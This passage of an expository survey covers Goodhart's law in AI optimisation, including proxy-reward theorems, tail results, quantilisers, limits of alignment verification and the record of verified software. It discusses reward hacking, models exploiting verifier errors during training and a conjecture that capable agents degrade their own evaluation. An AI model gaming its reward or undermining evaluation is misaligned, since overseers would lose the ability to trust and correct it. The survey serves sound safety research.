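At first the proxy works well, and the goal value rises to its maximum of 10. After that, each small gain in revenue reduces well-being by more than the last. Between the bottom two rows, revenue rises by about 0.02 and well-being falls by 10. If the floor were at −100, the platform would end with a goal value of about −94.

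The compactness condition matters because unlimited harm requires that returns diminish or costs rise as the agent pushes an attribute further. If the limit were a + w ≤ 10, the agent could keep trading well-being for revenue at one to one forever, and the goal value would stay at 10 however much well-being it gave up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that when the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy and a way of optimising it for which the goal value keeps returning above a fixed level.

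Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let people replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, switching the agent off at once gives the best guaranteed result, because the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a minute gain in revenue. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning roughly that it lowers an attribute omitted from the proxy only to free resources for raising the attributes it is optimising. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the amount a small increase in it adds to the goal value, divided by the resources the increase uses. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities and weights them as the goal does, then any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal, as long as the world stays near its present state.

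On the invented platform, revenue starts out 15 times as sensitive as well-being, so it is the right proxy at first. The sensitivities become equal when both attributes reach 5, and people should stop the agent then. If they react late, when revenue is 5.81 and well-being is 3, well-being is seven times as sensitive, and they can repair the damage by making it the new proxy.

This guarantee also requires the agent to change the world only slightly between corrections and not to hinder them. With more attributes, the process can stall before it reaches the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it reaches the best state if the agent can also hold every omitted attribute constant and people always choose the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy. But people would have to know at every interval which attributes matter most, and holding a large and partly unknown set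 of attributes constant is itself hard.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

In the platform example, the goal value began to fall because of diminishing returns. The same rise and fall can occur in a Markov decision process, even though returns there are linear in the visit counts and so don't diminish in that way. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

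The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners are deterministic policies. Optimising the proxy means moving through this solid to the point furthest in the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues assume that the agent always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, and the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than a right angle. When the agent reaches a face, it can no longer move straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the true return.

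A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the region is a triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 5). The true return of a point is its first coordinate, x, the proxy return is x + y, and the agent starts at (0, 0). The two rewards are 45 degrees apart. The agent first moves diagonally to (1, 1), where it meets the sloping side, and the true return rises from 0 to 1. It then slides up that side to (−1, 5), which raises the proxy return from 2 to 4 but lowers the true return from 1 to −1, below its starting value of 0.

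With 3x + y as the proxy, the angle is only about 18 degrees. The agent meets the same side at about (1.29, 0.43), but it now raises the proxy by moving down the side to (2, −1), and the true return rises to 2, the highest possible. The agent's destination switches from one corner to the other at a critical angle between those of the two proxies, about 27 degrees for this triangle. Both proxies are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but only one of them leads this agent to the wrong corner.

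Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return rises and then falls. They used small environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision processes, and obtained 30,400 data points. The true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Each proxy was a blend of two randomly drawn reward functions, so the figure indicates how common the effect is among random proxies. Proxies designed for a purpose could do better or worse.

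The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction could then be as much as φ + θ from the true reward's. It is sure to raise the true return only if φ + θ is less than a right angle, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The designers can check this without knowing the true reward, because cos φ is the proxy return gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of the most that any step could gain. They should stop the agent when this fraction falls below sin θ. On the steepest route the gain per unit of distance never increases, so later steps would not be safe either.

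In the triangle with the 45-degree proxy, the relative gain is 1 on the first stretch and about 0.32 on the slide. The slide's gain is below sin 45°, which is about 0.71, so the rule stops the agent at (1, 1), where the true return peaks. With the 18-degree proxy, the slide's relative gain is about 0.14, which is below sin θ at about 0.32, so the rule again stops the agent at the side. Stopping is a mistake in this case, because the true return is 1.29 there and would have risen to 2 if the agent had continued.

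The rule stops too soon because it has to be safe for every reward within the angle θ. It prevented the fall in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. They recommend it where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also needs visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and a correct value of θ. If the true reward lies outside the angle, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops.

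### When the tails of the error decide

Another group of theorems concerns only which items the agent selects, not how it moves. As in the regression formula, the proxy is the goal value plus an error. The effect of very strong selection depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values of the goal and the error become rare.

Suppose half of a large stock of items are good, with a goal value of 1, and half are bad, with a goal value of 0. Each item's score is its goal value plus an independent error, and someone accepts only items that score at least t. The error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³, a power law, so very large errors are uncommon but never extremely rare. To reach a threshold of 3, a good item needs an error of at least 2 (probability 1/8), and a bad item needs an error of at least 3 (probability 1/27). The odds that an accepted item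 is good are therefore 27 to 8, or 77%. At a threshold of 101, the probabilities are 1/100³ and 1/101³, which are almost equal, so the accepted items are hardly better than the stock.

With normal errors, by contrast, raising the threshold increases a good item's advantage. If the errors have a variance of 1, a good item is 17 times as likely as a bad one to reach a threshold of 3, and about 40,000 times as likely to reach 11. Exponential errors, which exceed x with probability e⁻ˣ, are the boundary case, where a good item is about 2.7 times as likely as a bad one to reach the threshold, whatever its value.

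| Threshold | Good items accepted, normal error | Good items accepted, exponential error | Good items accepted, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 73% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove versions of the last two columns for a goal value spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal value reaches a plateau if errors are exponential. If errors follow a power law, it rises, then falls back to the average for all items before selection. When the goal also follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal among the selected items approaches 1 if the goal has the heavier tail and turns negative if the error does.

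*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers a wider class of distributions. Selecting ever higher scores raises the expected goal value without limit if the goal value has no upper limit, the error is independent of the goal, and the error's tail is light enough. An exponential tail is already too heavy. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value returns to its ordinary average. An item then needs a huge error to reach a very high score, and because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out, being somewhat better or worse barely changes the item's chance of reaching that score.

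El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the score and the goal have a correlation ρ, they advise against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9 this is nearly half, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit does not apply in every case. For normal errors they find that selection can go much further, and in a case where both goal and error followed power laws, the harm began only around the top one in four million.

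#### Staying close to a trusted model

Kwa and colleagues mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model close to the original cannot exploit the reward model's errors very far. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if rewards have a heavy tail under the original model, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence.

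The proof constructs such a policy by making outputs with a reward above t occur with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. With a power-law tail of 1/x³ and c = 10, t = 1,000 gives a divergence of about 0.15, and t = 1,000,000 gives about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the divergence is about 10 in both cases, because outputs above the threshold were so improbable under the original model. When the divergence is close to zero and the true value has a light tail, the average true value must be close to the original model's, despite the large gain in reward.

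The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. To see whether real rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with exceptional scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though they come from small models and an incomplete search.

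#### When the error depends on the goal

With light tails and independent errors, hard optimisation should help, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline when they optimised against learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of the goal. They offer a counterexample in which the goal value is normal with variance 1, the error is normal with variance 4 for items whose goal value lies between −1 and 1, and all other items have no error. The scores are right on average at every goal value and the errors have light tails. But nearly all the very high scores belong to middling items, because only those can have large errors. Selection stops helping as the expected goal value approaches a limit, which Kwa and colleagues put at 0. Direct calculation appears to give 1, since middling items with goal values near 1 are by far the most likely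 to reach a very high score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when a proxy's error depends on the goal value, selecting for higher scores can lower the expected goal value without limit. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is heavier for worse items, so selecting ever higher scores favours ever worse items. Checking that the proxy is unbiased and equally precise everywhere would not reveal the problem.

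*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines two kinds of dependence between goal and error. In one, they are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. The expected goal value among items scoring above a high threshold m is then approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This value grows without limit as m rises, even though the correlation between score and goal fades among the selected items, so the paper calls this case "benign". Because a is larger than b, a + c is positive, which means that the score and goal were positively correlated before selection.

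In the other case the goal value is never negative, and worse items tend to have larger errors, which follow a power law overall. Expected goal value then falls towards zero, its minimum, as selection becomes stricter. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The paper uses "strong" only for a fall to the minimum, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it whenever the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the selected items. The power-law column above is therefore strong under their 2024 definition but only weak under the paper's 2025 definition.

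Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, since a score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a heavy upper tail. But they add that it can create a new specification error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related point about tests whose scores have a limited range. If the goal can take extremely bad values, the error is large wherever the goal is very bad, so the error's upper tail is essentially the goal's lower tail. A pass or fail verdict is the simplest bounded score, so if a program passes its tests and then destroys a company's records, the error is as large as the damage.

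### Quantilisers

Designers seldom know enough about the error to apply the tail theorems. Taylor's quantiliser, which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, gives a guarantee that requires much less knowledge. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, illustrates the danger of maximising with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

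The trusted distribution, or baseline, could here be the plans that human traders make. Demski and Garrabrant's bound limits how far the proxy overestimates the goal, whereas Taylor's limits cost, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. If the baseline takes an action with probability D, a quantiliser that draws from the top fraction q takes it with probability at most D/q, because it draws from a fraction q of the same distribution. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

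expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline,

provided that no cost is negative. The proof makes no other assumption about how cost and proxy are related, so it holds even when the proxy ranks the most harmful actions highest.

Suppose q = 0.01 and one in 10,000 of the traders' plans would crash the market at a cost of $1 billion, while the others cost nothing. The baseline's expected cost is $100,000 per plan, so the quantiliser's is at most $10 million. It reaches that figure if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%, where they make up one plan in 100. A maximiser would crash the market for certain if the highest-scoring plan were disastrous.

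If designers know only the baseline's expected cost, no method with the same guarantee can get a higher expected proxy score than the quantiliser. A method that took some action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline would break the bound if all of the cost came from that action, and the designers cannot rule that out. Any method with the guarantee must therefore keep every action within that limit, and the quantiliser already reaches it on the highest-scoring actions. A simpler procedure, which draws N actions from the baseline and takes the one that scores best, has a bound of the same form because it makes no action more than N times as likely.

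The guarantee can become very weak over a long series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions on successive days, and the baseline takes each with probability 1 in 1,000, so the chance of both is one in a million. If the agent quantilises each day separately with q = 0.01, the probability of each action could rise to 1 in 10 and that of the disaster to 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the baseline probability. Quantilising over whole two-day plans would restore the limit of 100 times the baseline probability, but the designers would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

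The bound also limits only cost and does not guarantee any benefit. A quantiliser accepts items above a threshold, which is the kind of selection the tail theorems describe. In the power-law example, a quantiliser that drew from the top 56% of the stock would pick a good item 89% of the time. Drawing from the top 8% would lower this to 77%, and from the top millionth to 51%. Reducing q loosens the guarantee and, with errors like these, also worsens the result.

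### The agent that the theorems assume

None of the harmful results depends on a disobedient agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent drives the proxy to its highest feasible value, Karwowski and colleagues' agent takes the steepest route towards it, and the tail theorems assume selection strictly by score. Skalse and colleagues assume less, since they only compare policies that the agent might move between as its score rises. A proof that an agent faithfully optimises P would confirm the assumption these theorems make about the agent, and so make their conclusions more likely to apply.

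Verification is more useful for the protective results, because some of their assumptions are about how the agent works. An engineer could try to prove that a program draws from the top 1% of its baseline, or that it stops when the relative gain falls below sin θ. Such a proof does not cover the remaining assumptions, which are about the world and the goal. If one in 100 of the traders' plans would crash the market, rather than the assumed one in 10,000, every plan in the top 1% could be disastrous, and a quantiliser that worked as specified could crash the market every time.

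## Theorems on what a verifier can certify

Checking that a quantiliser or a stopping rule works as designed would have limits even if every specification were perfect. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, general and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A general procedure certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover every possible input. A tractable procedure finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

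Agarwal doubts that anyone can define alignment precisely, because human values are hard to formalise completely, but assumes for the theorem that a definition exists. The trilemma therefore limits verification, not specification. If developers specified only that the output be in ascending order, even a verifier with all three properties would certify the sorting program that returns an empty list.

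### Having two properties out of three

A verifier that rejects every system is sound and tractable, and one that certifies every system is general and tractable. Both verifiers are useless, but they show that these two pairs of properties are possible. Agarwal gives more practical examples, though both need qualification.

To make verification sound and tractable, Agarwal proposes checking a network over a bounded range of inputs. The argument shows that checking takes polynomial time only for networks of a fixed size, but tractability concerns how the time grows with size. Engineers can get a fast and sound check for networks of any size if they accept that it will reject some good ones. Suppose a network copies its input, which lies between 0 and 1, into two neurons and outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a fast method that tracks only the range of each neuron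 finds only that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot certify that the output stays below 0.5.

Agarwal's example of combining generality and tractability is a reward model that certifies any system scoring above a threshold. The check is quick, but it can pass a misaligned system. It can also reject an aligned one, so it doesn't fully meet Agarwal's definition of generality. The problem is a specification error, so computing the score more carefully would not help.

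### The hardness of checking a network

Whether a verifier can be both sound and general depends on the type of system. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. A network of n such neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Within one pattern, the output is a linear function of the input, so a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a simple requirement, such as a limit on the output. A verifier that checks every pattern is sound and general, but 300 neurons already allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that this verification problem is NP-complete. Therefore, no method can always be fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

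For programs in a general-purpose language, no sound and general verifier exists, however slow. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a verifier could decide whether any given program ever outputs the word "delete". For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M silently and outputs "delete" once M finishes. We could then tell from the verifier's verdict on the new program whether M ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

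Agarwal applies the theorem to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Earlier results show that transformers can imitate any computer program if they can write out intermediate steps or calculate with unlimited precision. For transformers with either ability, combining soundness with generality is impossible, although Agarwal describes the difficulty as one of "tractability, not feasibility".

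Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular sorting program. Developers can also limit themselves to systems designed to be proved correct, as in proposals for guaranteed safe AI. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) concedes that some restricted systems and properties remain easy to verify despite such worst-case results. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length.

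Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them, but finite systems can still be too hard to check. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each position in a text attends to exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, even when every number in it has a fixed number of bits. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for this problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. If accepting an input stands for doing something forbidden, then checking that the transformer never does it means solving this problem.

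The difficulty arises because a small transformer can count extremely high. Its size needs to grow only polynomially in N for it to count to 2 raised to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10⁷⁷ for N = 8. The shortest input that triggers the forbidden behaviour can be similarly long. Nobody could give a deployed model such an input, so the theorem matters less for a model with a fixed input limit. Trying every input would still be infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 words.

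*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) derives a similar trilemma and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves. A verifier can in principle check one finite configuration, though this may take impractically long. However, no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite configurations, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the program's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

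That conclusion is too strong if designers may choose which changes to allow. They could let the system adopt only changes that come with a proof that they preserve the property. The system would reject some safe changes because nobody had found a proof for them, but it could keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code of this kind as a sacrifice that containment requires.

### Whether identical behaviour can hide different goals

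Agarwal argues that a verifier cannot combine soundness and tractability with generality because a system's goals cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the network's internal activity but not its outputs. A layer of 512 neurons can be arranged in 512! ways, about 10¹¹⁶⁶, that all compute the same function. Agarwal assumes that two systems can compute the same function yet differ in alignment, and argues that a sound verifier must give both the same verdict and so will be wrong about one of them.

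This contradicts another of the trilemma's assumptions, that alignment is a semantic property, meaning it depends only on the function a system computes. Under that assumption, two systems that compute the same function cannot differ in alignment. No definition of alignment satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem as stated does not apply to any.

Agarwal's evidence concerns systems that behave alike only in some situations. In a video game called CoinRun, for example, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the end learned to reach the end rather than the coin. They behaved like a coin-seeking agent during training but differently once the coin was elsewhere, so the two compute different functions. Two networks that differ only by swapped neurons always behave alike. Someone might still care about other kinds of internal differences, perhaps because further training could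 make two systems with the same function diverge. But they would then have to give up the assumption that alignment is semantic, which the use of Rice's theorem depends on.

The proof has another gap. Soundness, as Agarwal defines it, only forbids certifying a misaligned system. If only one of two such systems were aligned, a verifier that read their weights could certify that one, reject the other and still be sound.

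The impossibility result holds without the disputed assumption, because the hardness results alone show that no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once (assuming P ≠ NP in the ReLU case). Agarwal's other two arguments are separate routes to the same conclusion, so the theorem doesn't depend on them. Without the assumption, however, Agarwal's work no longer supports the claim that certifying alignment faces a barrier that ordinary software verification does not. Gumbau Mezquita's version doesn't rely on the assumption, because it defines safety as a set of acceptable functions.

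### What finite evidence can establish

Agarwal's remaining barrier concerns evidence. A verifier can try only finitely many inputs in polynomial time, and for any finite set of inputs, two systems can agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. This limits what testing can establish, but a verifier may also read the system's code or weights. For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is to return 0 knows its output on infinitely many inputs without running it. Agarwal's opening example is a sorting procedure, which people accept because a proof shows that it works on every list. The barrier therefore applies to verifiers that cannot look inside a system or cannot understand what they find there.

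If a system passes all n tests on randomly drawn inputs, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and it covers only failures the tests check for.

### Why training does not deliver exact pursuit

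Hardness results concern whether anyone could confirm that a system meets its specification exactly. The belief that training delivers such a system is common, and Maier and colleagues, who reject it, call it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Under it, a trained model does as well as possible on its objective, across the situations it will face after deployment. A standard result in learning theory splits the shortfall into three parts:

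loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.02, while the best network of the chosen design has a loss of 0.05. The difference of 0.03 is the approximation error, which arises because no network of that design can represent the ideal solution. The network that fits the training data best has a loss of 0.09 in the real world. The additional 0.04 is the estimation error, which arises because finite data represent the world imperfectly. Training ends at a network with a loss of 0.10, so the optimisation error is 0.01.

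Maier and colleagues state that none of these errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be. Developers often stop training early because the network has begun to fit chance patterns in the data. If training had ended at a loss of 0.07, the optimisation error would be −0.02. Their conclusion still holds, because the total shortfall can never be smaller than the approximation error, and a finite network almost certainly has some approximation error.

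An agent that pursues its objective exactly is therefore an idealisation, but the theorems about such agents still matter because an inexact agent can do most of the damage. On the invented platform that maximised revenue, an agent that reached revenue of 5.98 out of a possible 6.00 had already reduced well-being from 5.91 to zero.

Estimation error also changes the objective that training optimises. An image model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may learn to rely on the leaves around them, and then fail on insects against other backgrounds. The training data in effect define a second proxy, which differs from the written objective much as the written objective differs from the goal.

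#### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues use the theorems about tails to argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Nobody can measure the tails of the error and the goal, because nobody can write the goal down. In a general-purpose system, the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unspecified. They therefore think the error is unlikely to have the thinner tail, and they call the harmful case a "plausible default". They recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

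The weakest step is the inference from unknown tails to harm by default. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it heavy. The number of open respects doesn't settle whether the total error has a heavy tail either. One hundred independent normal errors, each with variance 1, add up to a normal error with a standard deviation of 10, which is larger but still has a thin tail. More open respects do raise the chance that at least one error has a heavy tail, which can be enough to give the total a heavy tail. But a goal with many components also has more ways to acquire a heavy tail, and the outcome depends on how the tails of the error and the goal compare.

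The argument is stronger if it rests on the stakes. If losing control is irreversible, even an unlikely failure may justify a limit. Developers would still not know where to set the limit, because leaving a safety margin requires knowing where the breaking point is.

### A verifier that is slightly wrong

Perfect certification is rarely possible, so it matters how far the true reward can fall below the measured one when the verifier makes a small error. *Grounded Scaling* bounds this gap at C√(2ε). The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if two distributions lie within KL divergence ε, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(ε/2). Rewards range from −C to C, so the average reward changes by at most 2C times this difference, which is C√(2ε). For ε = 0.02 and C = 1, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1 and the average rewards by at most 0.2.

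A real verifier can come very close to this limit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the verifier accepts half of the answers when only 40% are correct. The KL divergence is about 0.0204, the measured reward is 0 and the true reward is −0.2, so the gap between the two rewards is 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gap would be 0.1.

The proof takes ε as given, but ε depends on the model's outputs, which change during training. In an invented example, a model answers a hard task correctly 0.1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it gives a wrong answer that the verifier mistakenly accepts. The verifier rejects everything else. Training then makes all accepted answers more likely, in the same proportion, until the model produces only those.

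| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| Measured reward | −0.98 | 1.00 |
| True reward | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| ε | 0.016 | 2.4 |
| Largest loss the bound allows | 0.18 | 2.19 |

The verifier's rule does not change, yet ε rises from below 0.02 to a level at which the bound guarantees nothing. The model has improved and is now right 9% of the time, but its measured reward is that of a model that is always right. A value of ε measured before training therefore cannot be used to estimate the loss afterwards. *Grounded Scaling* recommends verifiers that adapt to the task, so that ε falls faster than the model overfits the proxy, but it does not prove that developers can keep ε falling that fast.

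Specification errors would also remain if ε were reduced to zero. *Grounded Scaling* favours checks against real events, such as whether a payment cleared or a parcel arrived. An agent could record every delivery accurately and still have ordered the wrong goods.

### When evaluation covers only part of quality

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this kind of omission with the economic theory of incomplete contracts. They build on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In the model, quality has N dimensions and evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns in each.

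The designers give dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each covered dimension a weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if a covered dimension had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one had the weight (1 − λ)wᵢ. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between correctness, which the evaluation checks perfectly, and readability, which it does not check. All the weights wᵢ and rᵢ are 1, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the highest total quality, 14.1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives correctness a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0.5, so it spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability, and the total is 13.4. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the total is 10.9. A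 faithful agent, which pursues only the evaluation, is the limiting case λ = 1. It spends nothing on readability, and the total is 10.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the best allocation would, and that overall quality suffers as long as every dimension receives some effort. They call their axioms undeniable, but the proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does not improve another, and they accept that the distortion is weaker when it does.

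They also err by placing no restriction on the form of the evaluation. They treat a single overall score (K = 1) as the extreme case, in which nearly everything escapes control. Yet a single score equal to the designers' own weighted sum would steer the agent perfectly. The harm comes from what the scores leave out, however many scores there are.

Wang and Huang also claim that, when effort is equally productive in every dimension, the agent puts too little effort into a covered dimension whenever rᵢ is below wᵢ. The coding example contradicts this. If the evaluation's weight on correctness falls to 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and it still puts 76 units of effort into correctness instead of the ideal 50.

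In another result, each tool an agent has adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The share falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The harm need not grow without limit, because thousands of new dimensions may matter very little to the designers.

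| Claim by Wang and Huang | Status |
|---|---|
| Uncovered dimensions never receive more than the ideal effort | Proved within the model |
| Comparing rᵢ with wᵢ shows which covered dimensions get too little effort | Presented as proved, but false in the example above |
| Coverage falls towards zero as tools multiply | Proved, if evaluation budgets grow slowly enough |
| Distortion then exceeds any given level | Presented as proved, but it relies on a step that the earlier proof does not contain |
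| Wider coverage and a lower λ make each other more valuable | Supported only by an informal explanation |
| Above some level of capability, agents start to degrade the evaluation | Conjecture with a partial argument |
| Just above that level, more capability can make results worse | Conjecture that depends on the previous one |

The two conjectures concern agents that can make their own output harder to assess. Wang and Huang expect this to benefit only capable agents, because a weak agent gains more from working on the task. A full proof would have to show how the net benefit of degrading the evaluation changes with capability, which they have not done in general.

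Designers in this model know every dimension of quality and could cover any one of them by spending resources on it. Großmann describes a case in which they could not. An AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. A new pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction then emerges, and the same help becomes dangerous. Großmann adds that widespread use of AI may change people's values, so a specification that matches the goal when designers write it can later stop matching it.

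## Verified software in practice and the proposals for guaranteed safe AI

No verifier works for every program, but engineers have written particular programs and proved them correct, including an operating-system kernel and a C compiler that are both usable in practice. The errors people later found in and around verified software show what a proof does not cover.

### The record of verified software

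seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. Among other things, this rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly code worked correctly. For some processors, later work removed the need to trust the compiler. Researchers also proved that the abstract description stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, leaving aside leaks through the timing of operations. That proof tested the specification rather than the code, although only against another written specification.

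seL4 has also held up under attack. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, recalls a project by the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The assumption about hardware is weaker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that attackers have compromised some verified systems through the physical properties of the machines. For example, reading one row of memory cells over and over can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, and a proof about the program's instructions does not cover this.

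CompCert translates C programs into assembly code. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler*, Leroy (2009) proved that when CompCert successfully compiles a program whose behaviour the C language defines, the assembly code behaves as the program prescribes. The proof relies on written models of C and the processor, and it doesn't cover the assembler and linker that produce the final machine code. It also doesn't show that the program does what it should, so CompCert would faithfully compile a sorting program that always returned an empty list.

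Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no errors in its verified middle stages, though they found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. Some of the errors they did find in CompCert were in a front end that Leroy's team had not yet verified, and one concerned the model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit the size of numbers inside instructions, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers too large to fit, which the assembler happened to reject.

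The best evidence on where such errors lie comes from distributed systems, which run on several computers and must stay consistent even when messages are late or lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three research systems that came with proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

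| Where the bugs lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified implementations of the protocols | 0 |

One of the specifications did not require the system to carry out each client's request exactly once, although its developers had intended to include that requirement. One of the tools could report success after the prover it relied on had crashed.

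The zero in the last row is good evidence that the proofs worked, but the 3 is a poor guide to how common specification errors are. A tester can recognise a crash without knowing what the developers wanted, but has to know their intentions to notice that a specification leaves something out. These systems also had goals that experts can state in a few lines, such as that all the computers agree on the order of requests. An AI system that gives medical advice has no goal that can be stated so briefly. Most of the 11 bugs in connecting code arose because the verified program relied on false assumptions about its surroundings. Any proof about an AI system acting in the physical world has to rely on many more assumptions about its surroundings.

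### A guarantee relative to a model

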